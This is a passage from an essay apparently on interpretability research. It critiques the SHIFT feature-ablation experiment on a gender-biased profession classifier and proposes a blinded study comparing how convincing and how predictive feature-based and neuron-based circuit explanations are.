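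The comparison is also unfair to neurons because gender may be spread over many more than 55 of them, so removing an equal number of units doesn't give an equal chance of removing the signal. A test with more neurons, taken from inside the MLP blocks as in the later work on Llama, might narrow the gap. It would also show whether people can interpret those neurons well enough to choose which ones to remove.

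The failed attempt with neurons is perhaps the clearest practical evidence for monosemantic units. A person who can't tell what a unit does has no basis for deciding whether to keep it. With features, the researchers' choices matched the label-based choices on overall accuracy and beat them by 13 percentage points on the worst group. Their judgements evidently contained useful information about what the classifier did.

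The task requires less of a person than judging a whole explanation, though. To remove a feature, someone only has to decide whether it is relevant to profession. They don't need to know how it interacts with other features or decide whether the explanation is convincing. A feature for women's names is a bad reason to call someone a nurse, and SHIFT works because the person believes the classifier uses it anyway.

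SHIFT can also succeed with wrong labels. If the researchers thought a feature responded to women's names when it really responded to feminine pronouns, they would still have been right to remove it. If they mistakenly removed a feature with almost no effect, the accuracy would hardly change. They removed all 55 features together, so the improvement supports the set of choices without confirming each one. A useful control would be to remove 55 of the 67 features at random. On average this would remove about 10 of the 12 features the researchers considered relevant, and the resulting accuracy would show how much their judgement added.

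The people making the choices had also designed the dataset, so they knew that gender was the unwanted signal. SHIFT doesn't require this knowledge in principle, but the experiment doesn't show how well the method works for someone without it. The experiment used only one small model and one pair of professions, and none of the other studies discussed here repeats it.

### A direct test of the claim

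None of the studies discussed here asked people to compare a neuron-based and a feature-based explanation of the same behaviour. The Dallas question comes close to allowing this comparison, since Arora and colleagues used neurons to explain how Llama answers it, and Lindsey and colleagues used features to explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku does. But the two explanations also differ in the model, the diagram and the amount of detail, and a reader might prefer one for any of those reasons.

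A fair test would use one model and explain each of a range of behaviours with both a feature circuit and a neuron circuit. Ameisen and colleagues say their method also works with MLP neurons in place of transcoder features, so the two circuits could have the same format. Researchers would adjust the circuits until they are equally faithful, then show readers all the units in each. If the neuron circuit needs more units, its length may partly explain why it is less convincing. A second comparison, with circuits of equal size, could separate the effect of length from the effect of the labels.

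The same people should write the labels for both versions, using the same amount of time and the same kinds of examples. Some readers should see neuron labels based on general text, and others should see labels based only on texts from the task. Comparing the two groups would test whether a neuron's other meanings still make an explanation less convincing when the prompt rules them out.

Readers shouldn't know which version they are seeing. The diagrams could call every node a "unit" and leave out raw activations, since those might reveal the version. The error nodes in a feature circuit are harder to disguise, but removing them would make the explanation look more complete than it is. Each reader should see only one version of each behaviour, because seeing one could influence their opinion of the other.

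Some of the explanations should be false. Researchers could make these by swapping labels between units, which leaves the circuit's faithfulness score unchanged. They would then have to intervene on the circuit to check that each altered explanation makes wrong predictions, because Méloux and colleagues' results suggest that some altered explanations might be valid alternatives.

Readers would first rate how convinced they were by the explanation, from 0 to 100. They would then predict what the model does on new prompts and after specific interventions, such as suppressing the units labelled "Texas". Another group would make the same predictions without an explanation, since people can often guess a model's answer from general knowledge. The questions should include some surprising results, like the 91 in the addition example, because these are harder to guess.

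Suppose feature explanations scored 75 for conviction when true and 70 when false, while neuron explanations scored 55 when true and 35 when false. The feature explanations would be more plausible, as the claim predicts, but readers would be better at recognising false neuron explanations than false feature explanations. If readers of the feature explanations also predicted the model's behaviour no better than readers of the neuron explanations, the clearer labels would have increased their confidence without improving their understanding of the model.
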